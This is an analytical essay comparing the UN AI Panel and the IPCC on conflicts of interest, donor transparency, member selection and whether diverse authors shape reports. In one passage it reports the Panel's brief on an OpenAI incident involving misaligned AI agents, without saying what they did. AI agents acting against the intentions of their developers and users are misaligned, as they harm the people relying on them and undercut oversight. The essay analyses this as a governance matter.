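Two of the UN's conflict rules, the ban on UN employees and the limit of two members per affiliation, can be applied without judgment. Everything else depends on someone evaluating the disclosures. The secretariat would be an awkward choice for this task. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. They were also unwilling to give that support role to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between it and the scientific work.

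The Panel could instead set up a committee of its own members with a few outside lawyers, much as the IPCC did. This would probably not need a new resolution, because the existing one leaves the Panel's procedures open. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee with recusal rules that keep members out of discussions that affect their interests. They also want the Panel to publish every member's declaration. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts individual forms in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.

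Publishing declarations suits the AI Panel better than it would suit the IPCC. Checking and publishing 40 declarations takes far less work than doing the same for 664, and the members are already public figures whose employers are listed on the UN's website. Readers also need the information more, because nobody outside the AI Panel has to approve its findings. Some good candidates might refuse to make their investments public, but with 65 applicants per seat, the UN could do without a few of them.

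### Ukraine's objection to the Russian expert

Ukraine supported the creation of the Panel and joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. But it abstained when the General Assembly voted on the members, because of Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. According to the United Nations' account of the meeting, Ukraine's representative said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with various Russian institutions, including Sberbank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. He said this was "based on available information", which suggests that Ukraine had not seen a declaration from Neznamov.

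The UN's account includes no reply from Russia, which voted for the list. The closest to an answer came from Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, when she briefed the General Assembly in June. She mentioned Russia among the members' home countries and said that scientists from across every divide had found it remarkably easy to agree on most issues. She said they were committed to each other and to humanity, not to any company or even their own countries, according to a UN transcript. Her remarks are encouraging about how the members work together, but they do not show what interests Neznamov has or whether he stayed out of any discussion because of them.

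Part of Ukraine's objection is to the Russian state, and a conflict-of-interest rule cannot resolve that. Governments had told the Secretary-General to give their nominations due consideration, so they could hardly treat nomination by a government as a conflict of interest. A rule barring people who work for state employers would exclude too many. By Tandon's count, the UK Met Office, the China Meteorological Administration and the European Commission each have five authors in AR7.

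A procedure like the IPCC's could handle the narrower complaint that Neznamov's employer could benefit from what he writes. A committee could ask him about his duties at the bank and, if necessary, keep him away from passages on AI in finance. But the procedure might not have satisfied Ukraine. Where appropriate, the IPCC lets the government that nominated an expert discuss a suspected conflict, but it has no such provision for a government that objects. Unless the committee made a public exception, Ukraine would not have known that anyone had looked into the matter.

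### Experts from technology and oil companies

The four employees of large American technology firms in Oweke's count appear, from the members' biographies, to be Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Oweke doubts that the Panel can protect its experts from undue influence by big technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. This danger is separate from personal profit, because a member who owns no shares may still hesitate to sign a finding that could end her career at the company, and serving in a personal capacity does not protect her job.

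Four of the 40 members could not win a vote by themselves, but they may still be able to soften the panel's findings. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 people must agree, they "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. A member who wants softer wording therefore has more influence than one vote in 40 would give. Ressa acknowledged that members had felt the pull of a field that depends heavily on industry money, but said they had "held the line".

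Others wanted industry scientists to take part within limits. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative opposed direct industry ties on the main expert committee. But *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a version of its proposal revised after the zero draft, would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and given companies a separate advisory council. The panel could then have used most of the companies' knowledge without giving them control of the final text.

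*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, takes a stricter position on the experts who advise on enforcing the European Union's AI Act. It argues that AI companies have spent years trying to capture academia, and that the European Commission cannot "actively manage" the resulting conflicts and must avoid even the appearance of one. It also warns that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the experts are not impartial. The argument is weaker for the UN Panel, which makes no decisions that a company could challenge. But it shows that counting company employees misses some conflicts, since a professor's laboratory may also depend on a company's grants. The IPCC would learn about such grants from its form.

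AR7 has raised a similar concern about oil. Tandon found five authors from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Saudi Arabia and one employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco, together less than 1% of the 664 authors. A general defence of such appointments is that, under its policy, the IPCC expects author teams to include people with different perspectives and affiliations. The IPCC also lists every author's institution, so readers can see these ties and check whether several of these authors are in the same chapter, but they cannot see how the Bureaus assessed the ties.

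The job that gives someone their expertise often also gives them a conflict of interest, so it matters what they will be writing about. Nickel, who leads alignment research at Meta, probably knows things about how companies test their systems that few academics know, which makes him useful in most discussions of safety. But he would have a conflict if he drafted a comparison of Meta's safety record with its competitors'. The other members could question him about Meta, as they would an outside expert, and then write the passage without him.

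Likewise, an oil company's engineer may be one of the best judges of how much carbon dioxide old wells can store, but oil companies have an interest in optimistic answers. A chapter team could reasonably include him as long as someone without such an employer knows the subject well enough to challenge him. The conflict of interest is most dangerous when nobody else can check the insider's claims, which is also when his knowledge is most valuable. This is especially true in AI, where companies keep much of the evidence to themselves.

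The AI Panel's first thematic brief clearly shows why rules on recusal were needed. It assessed an incident involving OpenAI, in which Tadesse's employer, Microsoft, has invested heavily. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI. Employees of an investor might gain from a mild assessment, and employees of a competitor from a harsh one. None of this implies that any of them behaved badly, and Tadesse works on sustainability, humanitarian aid and health. But a rule would have settled in advance who could draft the brief. For the Panel's preliminary report, members ranked and chose the working groups where they thought their expertise would be most useful, according to Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio. This is a sensible use of expertise, but it can also bring company employees to the subjects where their employers have most at stake.

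Without such rules, even reasonable statements invite suspicion. At an event in New York in September, a reporter asked about former AI company employees who had warned that the technology might wipe out humanity. One of them had left Google DeepMind in July. According to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". A sceptic could say she was defending her employer, but Ressa, who has no such employer, also criticised apocalyptic talk at the event, and Bengio called for a rational discussion that included the uncertainty and severity of the risks. The remark is poor evidence that Barral's job influenced her. The situation still fits the IPCC's description of a potential conflict, in which a reasonable person could question someone's objectivity.

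Members who don't work for companies can also have interests to declare. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has a professional interest in how seriously governments take the dangers of AI. He would probably have to declare his post there under the IPCC's rules. His opinion that AI is dangerous would count as a bias, which the selectors should balance with other views.

### The Panel's donors

A panel's funders can also create conflicts of interest. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British outlet Byline Times on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

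That acknowledgement does not mean the donors changed anything the Panel wrote. Members are unpaid, so a donor has less influence over each member than an employer does. But the Panel needs money to meet, and if it has only a few donors, it may be reluctant to offend any of them. In June, Bengio asked governments to fund more retreats like the one in Madrid in April, which he said had been vital to finishing the preliminary report on time.

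In July, Tucker and colleagues listed the funders that the Panel had named: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The Panel had not said how much each gave, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. The website that published their article disclosed that it had also received grants from the Omidyar Network. The General Assembly had asked for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", which a list of names without amounts hardly provides.

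The Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, published in the same week as Ahmed's report, shows how undisclosed ties can affect a reader's trust. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the brief for treating the incident mainly as a failure to align the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight, and complain of the Panel's "structural opacity". The brief does attribute the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training and deployment, and it discusses making companies liable for damage. This does not fit well with the idea that the Panel went easy on OpenAI, but a reader who knows about the donors could still conclude that it did. Full information about the donors would let readers judge for themselves.

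If a Bureau member or an author had a conflict like this, the IPCC would have to find a remedy or, for an author, explain publicly why it had made an exception. The UN's rules include no step after an acknowledgement. Declarations by individual members would not be enough anyway, because the conflict may be a donor's. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no government's money goes to a particular output. This would reduce each donor's influence, but it would not help if most of the pooled money came from people with similar investments.

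### The General Assembly votes on the list

Governments had to vote on the AI Panel's members, which they don't do for IPCC authors. The General Assembly voted on 12 February 2026, eight days after Guterres submitted his list, which left governments little time to check 40 people for conflicts of interest. They also had to accept or reject the list as a whole.

The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not vote. According to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

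A single vote on the whole list protects its balance. If governments could vote on each name, they might trade votes or remove their rivals' experts, and each removal could leave the Panel without a specialist or a region without a seat. But a government that objects to one person can express this in the vote only by withholding support from all 40, as Ukraine did.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, made three main objections. She called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Finally, she criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

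The objection about the mandate came late. The General Assembly had created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, and the United States could have asked for a vote then. It was willing to oppose a resolution alone: according to the UN's account of the meeting, it cast the only vote against another resolution that day, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The objection about sovereignty is also weak, because the Panel can only report on research, not regulate. Authoritarian governments might still try to influence what it reports, but the nationality cap limits each country to two members.

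Lovelace was right that the UN had disclosed little about how it chose the members. But a fuller account probably would not have changed the American vote, because her other objections would have applied to any UN panel on AI. By then the United States had also stopped nominating authors for the IPCC, whose selection process is much better documented.

Most other speakers welcomed the appointments. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, supported the Secretary-General's list and regretted that a vote had been called. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and other countries, asked the members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it called essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The United Kingdom said the Panel would need people to trust its independence, rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives. It urged the members to agree on how they would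 write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### Did representation win acceptance?

At least 81 of the 117 governments that voted for the Panel had none of their own citizens on it. The members hold 37 nationalities, but one of these is American and the United States did not vote in favour, so at most 36 of the votes came from countries with a member. Paraguay, Tunisia and Ukraine are not in IISD's list of nationalities, but about 150 other countries have no member either, so this does little to explain why those three withheld their support.

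The United States objected to the Panel even though two of its members are American. Both are academics whom their government may not have nominated, and a government may see little value in a compatriot it did not choose. Four others on the list worked for American technology companies, but they are citizens of France, Germany, Italy and Ethiopia. If the United States had mainly wanted different Americans, Lovelace would probably have said so, but the reports of her speech mention no complaint about any member. She objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether the United States would accept one with a different design.

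The American vote is therefore weak evidence against representation, because a government that opposed the panel itself was unlikely to accept any choice of 40 people. Ukraine's abstention is more informative, because Ukraine wanted a panel but abstained over a seat for a Russian expert. Wider representation can reduce acceptance as well as increase it, especially when two governments are at war.

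The 117 votes in favour are evidence that most governments found the list acceptable, but not that its balance was the reason. The vote took place before the Panel had written anything, and a yes vote did not commit a government to the Panel's findings. Some governments may have voted yes because they wanted a UN body on AI, and might have accepted a less balanced list. The Group of 77 praised the list's geographical breadth, but many of the votes came from countries outside the group, so a good number of its 134 members did not vote.

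Governments also asked for different things from the people they had just appointed. China wanted the Panel to reflect the experiences and needs of countries at different stages of development, and Iran, which has a member on the Panel, said the voice of developing countries must be heard. The European Union and Britain put more emphasis on independence. A balanced list partly meets the demand for representation, but independence depends on procedures that governments had not seen when they voted. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the Panel to publish how it makes decisions when its members disagree.

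## Whether those chosen have a real say

A list of experts does not show whether anyone listens to them. In the IPCC's statistics, a lead author from Ghana counts as one African author whether she argues for a finding and sees it in the final chapter, or joins calls at midnight while two colleagues who have written together for years do the drafting.

Representation adds local knowledge to a report only if the experts it brings in can influence the text and use that influence to change what it covers. The IPCC has surveyed its contributors about their influence, and several authors have described their own experience. There is less evidence on coverage, and the UN AI Panel has existed for less than a year.

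### What IPCC authors say about their influence

IPCC member governments set up a Task Group on Gender in March 2018, according to a progress report by the IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026), which later took over the group's work. The task group sent a survey to 1,520 people who had contributed to the IPCC, asking how colleagues had treated them, whether they had seen bias and what made it hard to contribute. It received 533 replies and presented the results to governments in May 2019.

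At least three-quarters of respondents rated their experience of being respected and listened to as good or excellent, and 79% felt positive about how transparent decisions were. But women and men differed a good deal on other questions.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that discussions represented all points of view | 64% | 78% |
| Had seen a woman being ignored | 52% | 30% |
| Had seen someone patronise a woman | 41% | 27% |
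| Had seen someone else take credit for a woman's idea | 38% | 24% |
| Found it hard to contribute because of childcare | 44% | 24% |
| Lacked the confidence to challenge others | 40% | 26% |

These figures count witnesses rather than incidents, so one dismissive remark in a meeting of 15 people could add 15 witnesses. Women were also more likely than men to reply (39% against 28%), and people who had a bad experience may have been keener to answer, so the rates among all contributors could be lower. Still, more than a third of both women and men thought male scientists dominated the discussions and the writing, and the men had no obvious reason to exaggerate this.

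About a third of the women had heard at least one hint that they owed their place in the IPCC to being female. A rule on balance can leave the people it brings in with less influence if their colleagues assume they are there to fill a quota. Women's higher selection rates do not justify that assumption.

More than 100 women who had been IPCC authors replied to an earlier survey, covered in Popular Science's *The UN Climate Panel needs more women*. Many said that colleagues treated them well and that they could influence the report. Others said that some women were poorly heard, and that race, nationality, command of English and academic discipline all made a difference. Miriam Gay-Antaki, one of the researchers, said there was "no single female voice", because a woman of colour from the global South will have different priorities from a white woman from the North. A chapter with equal numbers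 of women and men could therefore still lack the women who are most often ignored.

Some authors have been much more critical. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own work for AR6 in *Diversity in IPCC author’s composition does not equate to inclusion*. Shobha Maharaj also led *Adverse Climate*, an essay in which AR6 authors, mostly from Working Group II, describe what kept them from participating fully. It argues that privileged scientists attribute their success to merit and overlook the advantages behind it. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, who began work on AR6 in 2019, was stunned by how the IPCC treated researchers from the global South.

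These accounts explain how an author can be selected and still have little influence, but they cannot show how often this happens, because people with a complaint are more likely to write about their experience. They are also not fully independent of each other, since Maharaj contributed to two of them. Despite her criticism, the IPCC made her a coordinating lead author for AR7.

A newer survey could show whether matters improved during AR6. The Gender Action Team commissioned one on diversity and inclusion, which was completed in July 2023, and put its findings on the agenda of an expert meeting in September 2025. But the meeting's draft recommendations, which governments received in March 2026, mention the survey without giving its results. AR7's authors had started work three months earlier, and their chapter leaders could have used the findings.

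### Time, language, money and access to research

The task group's survey also asked what made it hard to contribute. The most common answer was lack of time, given by 55% of respondents. About a third named childcare, a lack of confidence, poor access to computers or research materials, or too little financial support from their own country. Only 24% said limited writing skills held them back, but 64% thought this was a barrier for others. If authors underestimate their colleagues' writing skills, they may keep the drafting to themselves.

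How much time an author has for an assessment depends largely on her employer. Linda Yanti Sulistiawati, an Indonesian law professor and a lead author for AR6, said in the IPCC Working Group II interview *Candid sharing by past and present IPCC author, Dr. Linda Yanti Sulistiawati* that the role complemented her job, since she had to read new research on her subject anyway. A lecturer who teaches all day, or an official who runs a flood programme, has to do the same reading outside working hours.

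Most IPCC authors are not native English speakers. The draft recommendations from the 2025 meeting describe translating complex discussions in one's head for hours as exhausting. By the time an author has composed a sentence, the others may have moved on. Several of the proposed remedies are simple, such as a few minutes of silent writing before a discussion or a way to send in questions anonymously.

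Money affects who can attend meetings. The IPCC's trust fund helps with travel, but experts may also need visas. The draft asks the secretariat to send tickets and visa letters at least three months ahead to experts from the least developed countries and small island states. AR7's lead authors have only four week-long meetings, so an author who misses one because of a late visa loses a quarter of her in-person time with the team.

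IPCC authors need access to journals because they have to judge other people's research. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found that many of the studies cited in Working Group I's AR6 report were behind a paywall. An author whose university cannot afford the subscription has to ask a colleague for the paper or take the colleague's word for what is in it, which leaves her in a weak position to disagree.

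### Who leads the drafting

Coordinating lead authors have the most formal power over a chapter, so having more lead authors from a group may change little if the same kind of people still run the chapters. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* reports that author teams have become more diverse, but that senior authors only partly reflect this change.

Practitioners, who apply climate knowledge outside universities, have had a similar experience. *Science for implementation* reports that the number of practitioners leading chapters did not change between AR5 and AR6, although practitioners made up a larger share of review editors, who do not draft text. All but one of the 29 practitioners it surveyed who had worked for the IPCC had a postgraduate education, so the IPCC may be choosing the practitioners who most resemble its academics.

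Informal ties can matter as much as titles. *Who writes international climate change reports?* describes how Corbera and his colleagues used the CVs of AR5's Working Group III authors to map where they had trained and which of them had written papers together. More of these authors had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, although the IPCC listed them under a much wider range of countries. The full study, *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, also found that ties between co-authors were very uneven.

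Authors who have published together already know each other's methods and can settle a disagreement with a phone call. A newcomer has the same formal role but has to earn their trust during the project. The map records who had worked together but not who wrote which paragraph, so it cannot prove that the well-connected authors got their way. A Kenyan scientist with a doctorate from Michigan still has her knowledge of Kenya, but her training may mean that she learned to frame the problem the same way as her American colleagues. Corbera suggests that the shortage of scholars trained in the South is a structural problem that the IPCC may be unable to solve.

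A seat may also give influence to the author's government. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that shared nationality creates ties between authors and governments that can bias a report. They test this on governments' comments on the draft of Working Group III's latest Summary for Policymakers. If they are right, the 84 or more member countries without an AR7 author are at a disadvantage even in the review meant to give every government a say. This would be a reason to spread seats more widely, but also to doubt that authors always act purely as individuals.

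### Whether a more varied team assesses different research

The IPCC considers geography when selecting authors, partly so that "questions of importance to particular regions are not overlooked" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The research those authors cite gives some idea of whether this works.

Carbon Brief's analysis suggests that the AR6 physical science report drew on a narrow range of sources. Of the 13,500 works cited, 99.95% were in English, leaving about seven in all other languages. Three-quarters had at least one author based in the United States or Britain. This figure somewhat overstates the two countries' dominance, because a paper by 20 scientists from 12 countries counts if one of them works in London. Even so, the literature cited in this report was clearly much less varied than AR6's authors, 45% of whom came from developing countries and economies in transition.

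Authors from those countries may still have had an effect, since the range might have been even narrower without them. Physical climate science is also probably the field least likely to have important work in other languages. A better test would compare chapters on similar subjects with different teams, or the same region's chapter in two successive reports. Working Group II's regional chapters would suit this well, because studies of local farming or flooding are more likely to appear in national journals.

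Sulistiawati's experience suggests why new authors may change the sources less than one would hope. She said she was always conscious of including developing countries' perspectives in her sections but had less literature from those countries to draw on. IPCC authors assess existing research, so if nobody has studied heat deaths in Niamey, an author from Niger can insist that the chapter mention the gap, but she has no studies to cite.

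Authors also disagree about what counts as research. IIED (2026), a British environment and development institute, interviewed nine authors from the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, about Indigenous knowledge. IIED concluded that AR6 had recognised such knowledge better than earlier reports but that significant barriers remained, whereas IPBES had built it into its basic framework. All nine had worked with Indigenous knowledge, so they probably valued it more than most authors do. *Adverse Climate* includes the sharper complaint that scientists often accept other forms of knowledge only once Western methods have verified them.

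Readers need to be able to check the IPCC's claims, so it has good reason to be cautious about unwritten observations, which are hard to check. But in parts of the Arctic, a community's memory of when the ice used to form may be the only record from before instruments. An author who knows the community can judge and report how reliable that memory is. In such cases, a more varied team can add evidence that the other authors would not have known how to use.

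### Whether balance leaves gaps in expertise

The opposing worry is that a team chosen for balance may lack the specialist it needs. The best-known possible example is the false claim about Himalayan glaciers in Working Group II's chapter on Asia in the Fourth Assessment Report. According to the 2010 review, nearly everyone who wrote the regional chapters came from the region covered. A leading glaciologist on the team would probably have caught the mistake.

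But the preference for regional authors did not rule out a glaciologist on the team, since many work in Asia. Reviewers from anywhere in the world could also have corrected the sentence. A general failure to check sources explains the error at least as well as too much emphasis on balance does.

More recently, the IPCC had to invite another 27 people for its report on short-lived pollutants. This shows that selectors can leave gaps, but not that they did so by putting region or gender first. They may have misjudged what the chapters would need.

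There is little direct evidence that seeking balance has deprived the IPCC of important expertise. Such evidence is hard to find because the IPCC does not publish whom it passed over or why. The risk is real in narrow fields with few candidates. Sulistiawati said that chapter teams can turn to contributing authors when gaps arise. This depends on someone on the team knowing enough to notice the gap.

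### The expert meeting of September 2025

The Gender Action Team's expert meeting took place in Geneva and online from 23 to 25 September 2025, with 114 participants, including IPCC authors and Bureau members, government officials, UN staff, and people from Indigenous organisations and children's charities. About two-thirds of the experts selected were women. People who accept an invitation to a three-day meeting on inclusion are likely to favour more inclusion, so the results do not represent the views of IPCC authors in general.

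The most contentious draft recommendation is probably that the Bureau could, "if deemed necessary", consider minimum numbers of participants from certain subregions and groups when it selects authors. The draft also suggests that the Gender Action Team first identify who is missing from the IPCC's activities and then recommend minimum targets. It lists women, Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, children and young people among the groups that might need targets.

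The organisers state that "agreement was not always reached", but not which proposals divided the meeting. Nearly everyone may have supported the minimum numbers, or a small group may have.

Minimums for this many groups would be hard to apply to a single chapter. Working Group II's teams average fewer than 12 people and must already balance fields, regions, gender and experience. One person can count towards several minimums, but selectors would then compete for the few people who do, and might ask a young Indigenous woman from the Pacific to speak for four groups. The Bureau would also need to know who belongs to each group. The draft proposes voluntary questions on the nomination form, but a disabled scientist may not want to disclose her disability to improve her chances of selection. Targets for a whole Working Group would avoid the worst of these problems.

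The draft also urges the Bureau to "move beyond academic excellence" and balance by region. Its examples include anthropologists, practitioners and economists from outside the mainstream, who would bring knowledge that a ranking by citations misses. Even a panel with excellent economists has a gap in its expertise if they all belong to one school. The advice could also mean choosing people who know less, which would justify the worry about expertise, but the examples suggest a more sensible aim.

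Another proposal would require selectors to show statistics on every planned list to the Gender Action Team before sending invitations. The team already reviewed draft figures for AR7, so this would make a useful practice mandatory.

Many of the other proposals are about what happens after selection. Meeting chairs would learn how to run an inclusive discussion and would track who speaks and for how long. New authors would have experienced mentors. Each chapter team would write its own code of conduct, an independent ombudsperson would hear complaints, and colleagues would evaluate Bureau members and coordinating lead authors. None of this takes a seat from anyone, so it avoids the conflict between expertise and representation. It also helps the panel use the expertise it already has, since specialists who never get to speak can contribute little.

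The IPCC has hired the consulting firm Ernst & Young on a three-year contract to provide the training. The first session took place in Paris in December 2025, at the AR7 authors' first meeting. Another session, for Bureau members and staff, drew 46 people in February 2026. Attendance does not show whether meetings have improved, but the IPCC could find out by asking the AR7 authors the task group's questions and comparing their answers with those from 2019.

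### How the UN AI Panel did its work

The UN AI Panel's members had much less time to get to know one another. They worked on their preliminary report for three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That is nearly five online meetings a week for people with other jobs. A time that suits members in California and Australia falls in the middle of the night in Nairobi, so somebody was usually tired or absent.

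The members divided themselves among seven working groups, with fewer than six people in each on average. A member can have a lot of influence in a group that small, but has to rely on colleagues for the other six subjects. The Panel met in person only once, so most members had few chances to question another group's chapter face to face.

Much of the help came from UN staff. The report credits nine rapporteurs: three from UNESCO, two each from ITU and the UN human rights office, and one each from the UN's industrial development organisation and its peacekeeping department. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel on content, and the Panel says it had full discretion over what the report included. However, governments had barred UN employees from membership, apparently to keep the agencies at a distance. Whoever writes up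 a discussion can influence which points reach the next draft, so the Panel should explain what the rapporteurs did.

Outside researchers also helped, including members of Bengio's institute, Mila. But the Panel describes the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which suggests most of that consultation was still to come.

According to the report's disclaimer, the text reflects a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. This helps 40 people finish on time, but readers can't tell when a member was overruled on, say, the risk of losing control over AI. IPCC lead authors have to record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus. The UN Panel could do the same without naming anyone, since it says its mandate covers disagreements as well as agreement.

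### Traces of the members in the preliminary report

The choice of members seems to have affected what the Panel wrote. The report gives a good deal of space to languages that AI systems handle badly. One example is Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The studies it cites include one on language models for African languages, led by Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates, and one on inequality between languages, co-written by Anna Korhonen of Finland. Both are Panel members, and neither has an African nationality, so their knowledge came from their research. The report also cites work on children's rights by Sonia Livingstone, the member who studies children's lives online.

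A section on open-source AI mentions models from Europe, the Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea as well as the more familiar American and Chinese ones. All of these places have members on the Panel, and a less international panel might have listed fewer models.

The same influence can be a problem. One of the Russian models, GigaChat, comes from Sberbank, which employs Andrei Neznamov. The report also lists Sberbank's conference, AI Journey, among the places where developers, governments and scientists already talk to each other. Both may deserve mention, and readers cannot tell who suggested them. But a member who brings in sources that others would have missed may also bring in his employer's, so a varied panel needs rules on recusal as much as a uniform one does.

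The Panel acknowledges that research does not yet show clearly how AI affects jobs, or whether gains on single tasks will add up to growth across the economy. It has only one economist to cover these subjects, who is not a labour specialist. The uncertainty is probably real, since economists who study these questions full-time also disagree. But a panel with more economists could have explained better which studies conflict and why.

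Like the IPCC, the Panel can only synthesise existing research. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that industry pays for much AI research, which favours commercial uses over effects on society. Appointing more members who care about those effects would not increase the number of studies the Panel can draw on.

### How others received the report

The UN itself was enthusiastic. António Guterres said at the launch that "the science is here" (UN News, 2026). Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said in a United Nations press release that the report had put the facts on record, "independently verified". This was generous, because the report's main round of outside consultation had not yet happened. Neither man was a neutral judge, since both had helped to set up the Panel.

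The co-chairs spoke for the Panel in public, and both stressed the dangers. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and that Maria Ressa said the risks were too high on the current path. In the executive summary, the Panel promises a balance between optimism and pessimism. The co-chairs' warnings are compatible with that promise, but most people will hear the co-chairs and not the other 38 members, so the choice of co-chairs affects the public message more than the choice of the other members does.

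The most detailed outside criticism came from Tucker and colleagues, but an article by five people does not show what AI researchers in general thought. They were right to ask for published rules on disagreements, because the disclaimer's few lines on "broad consensus" are no substitute for such rules.

The UN panel's 40 members, who have 37 nationalities, were able to agree on a text, which was far from certain when governments voted on their appointment. Their agreement does not show whether they all had a say in the text. Nobody has surveyed them as the IPCC surveyed its contributors, and four months is too short to see whether members drop out or a small group takes over the writing.

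The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should be a better test. It will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. By then, members will have worked together for more than a year, and outside experts will have had time to comment. If the Panel names the people who drafted each chapter and records where they disagreed, readers will be able to see for the first time who influenced what.
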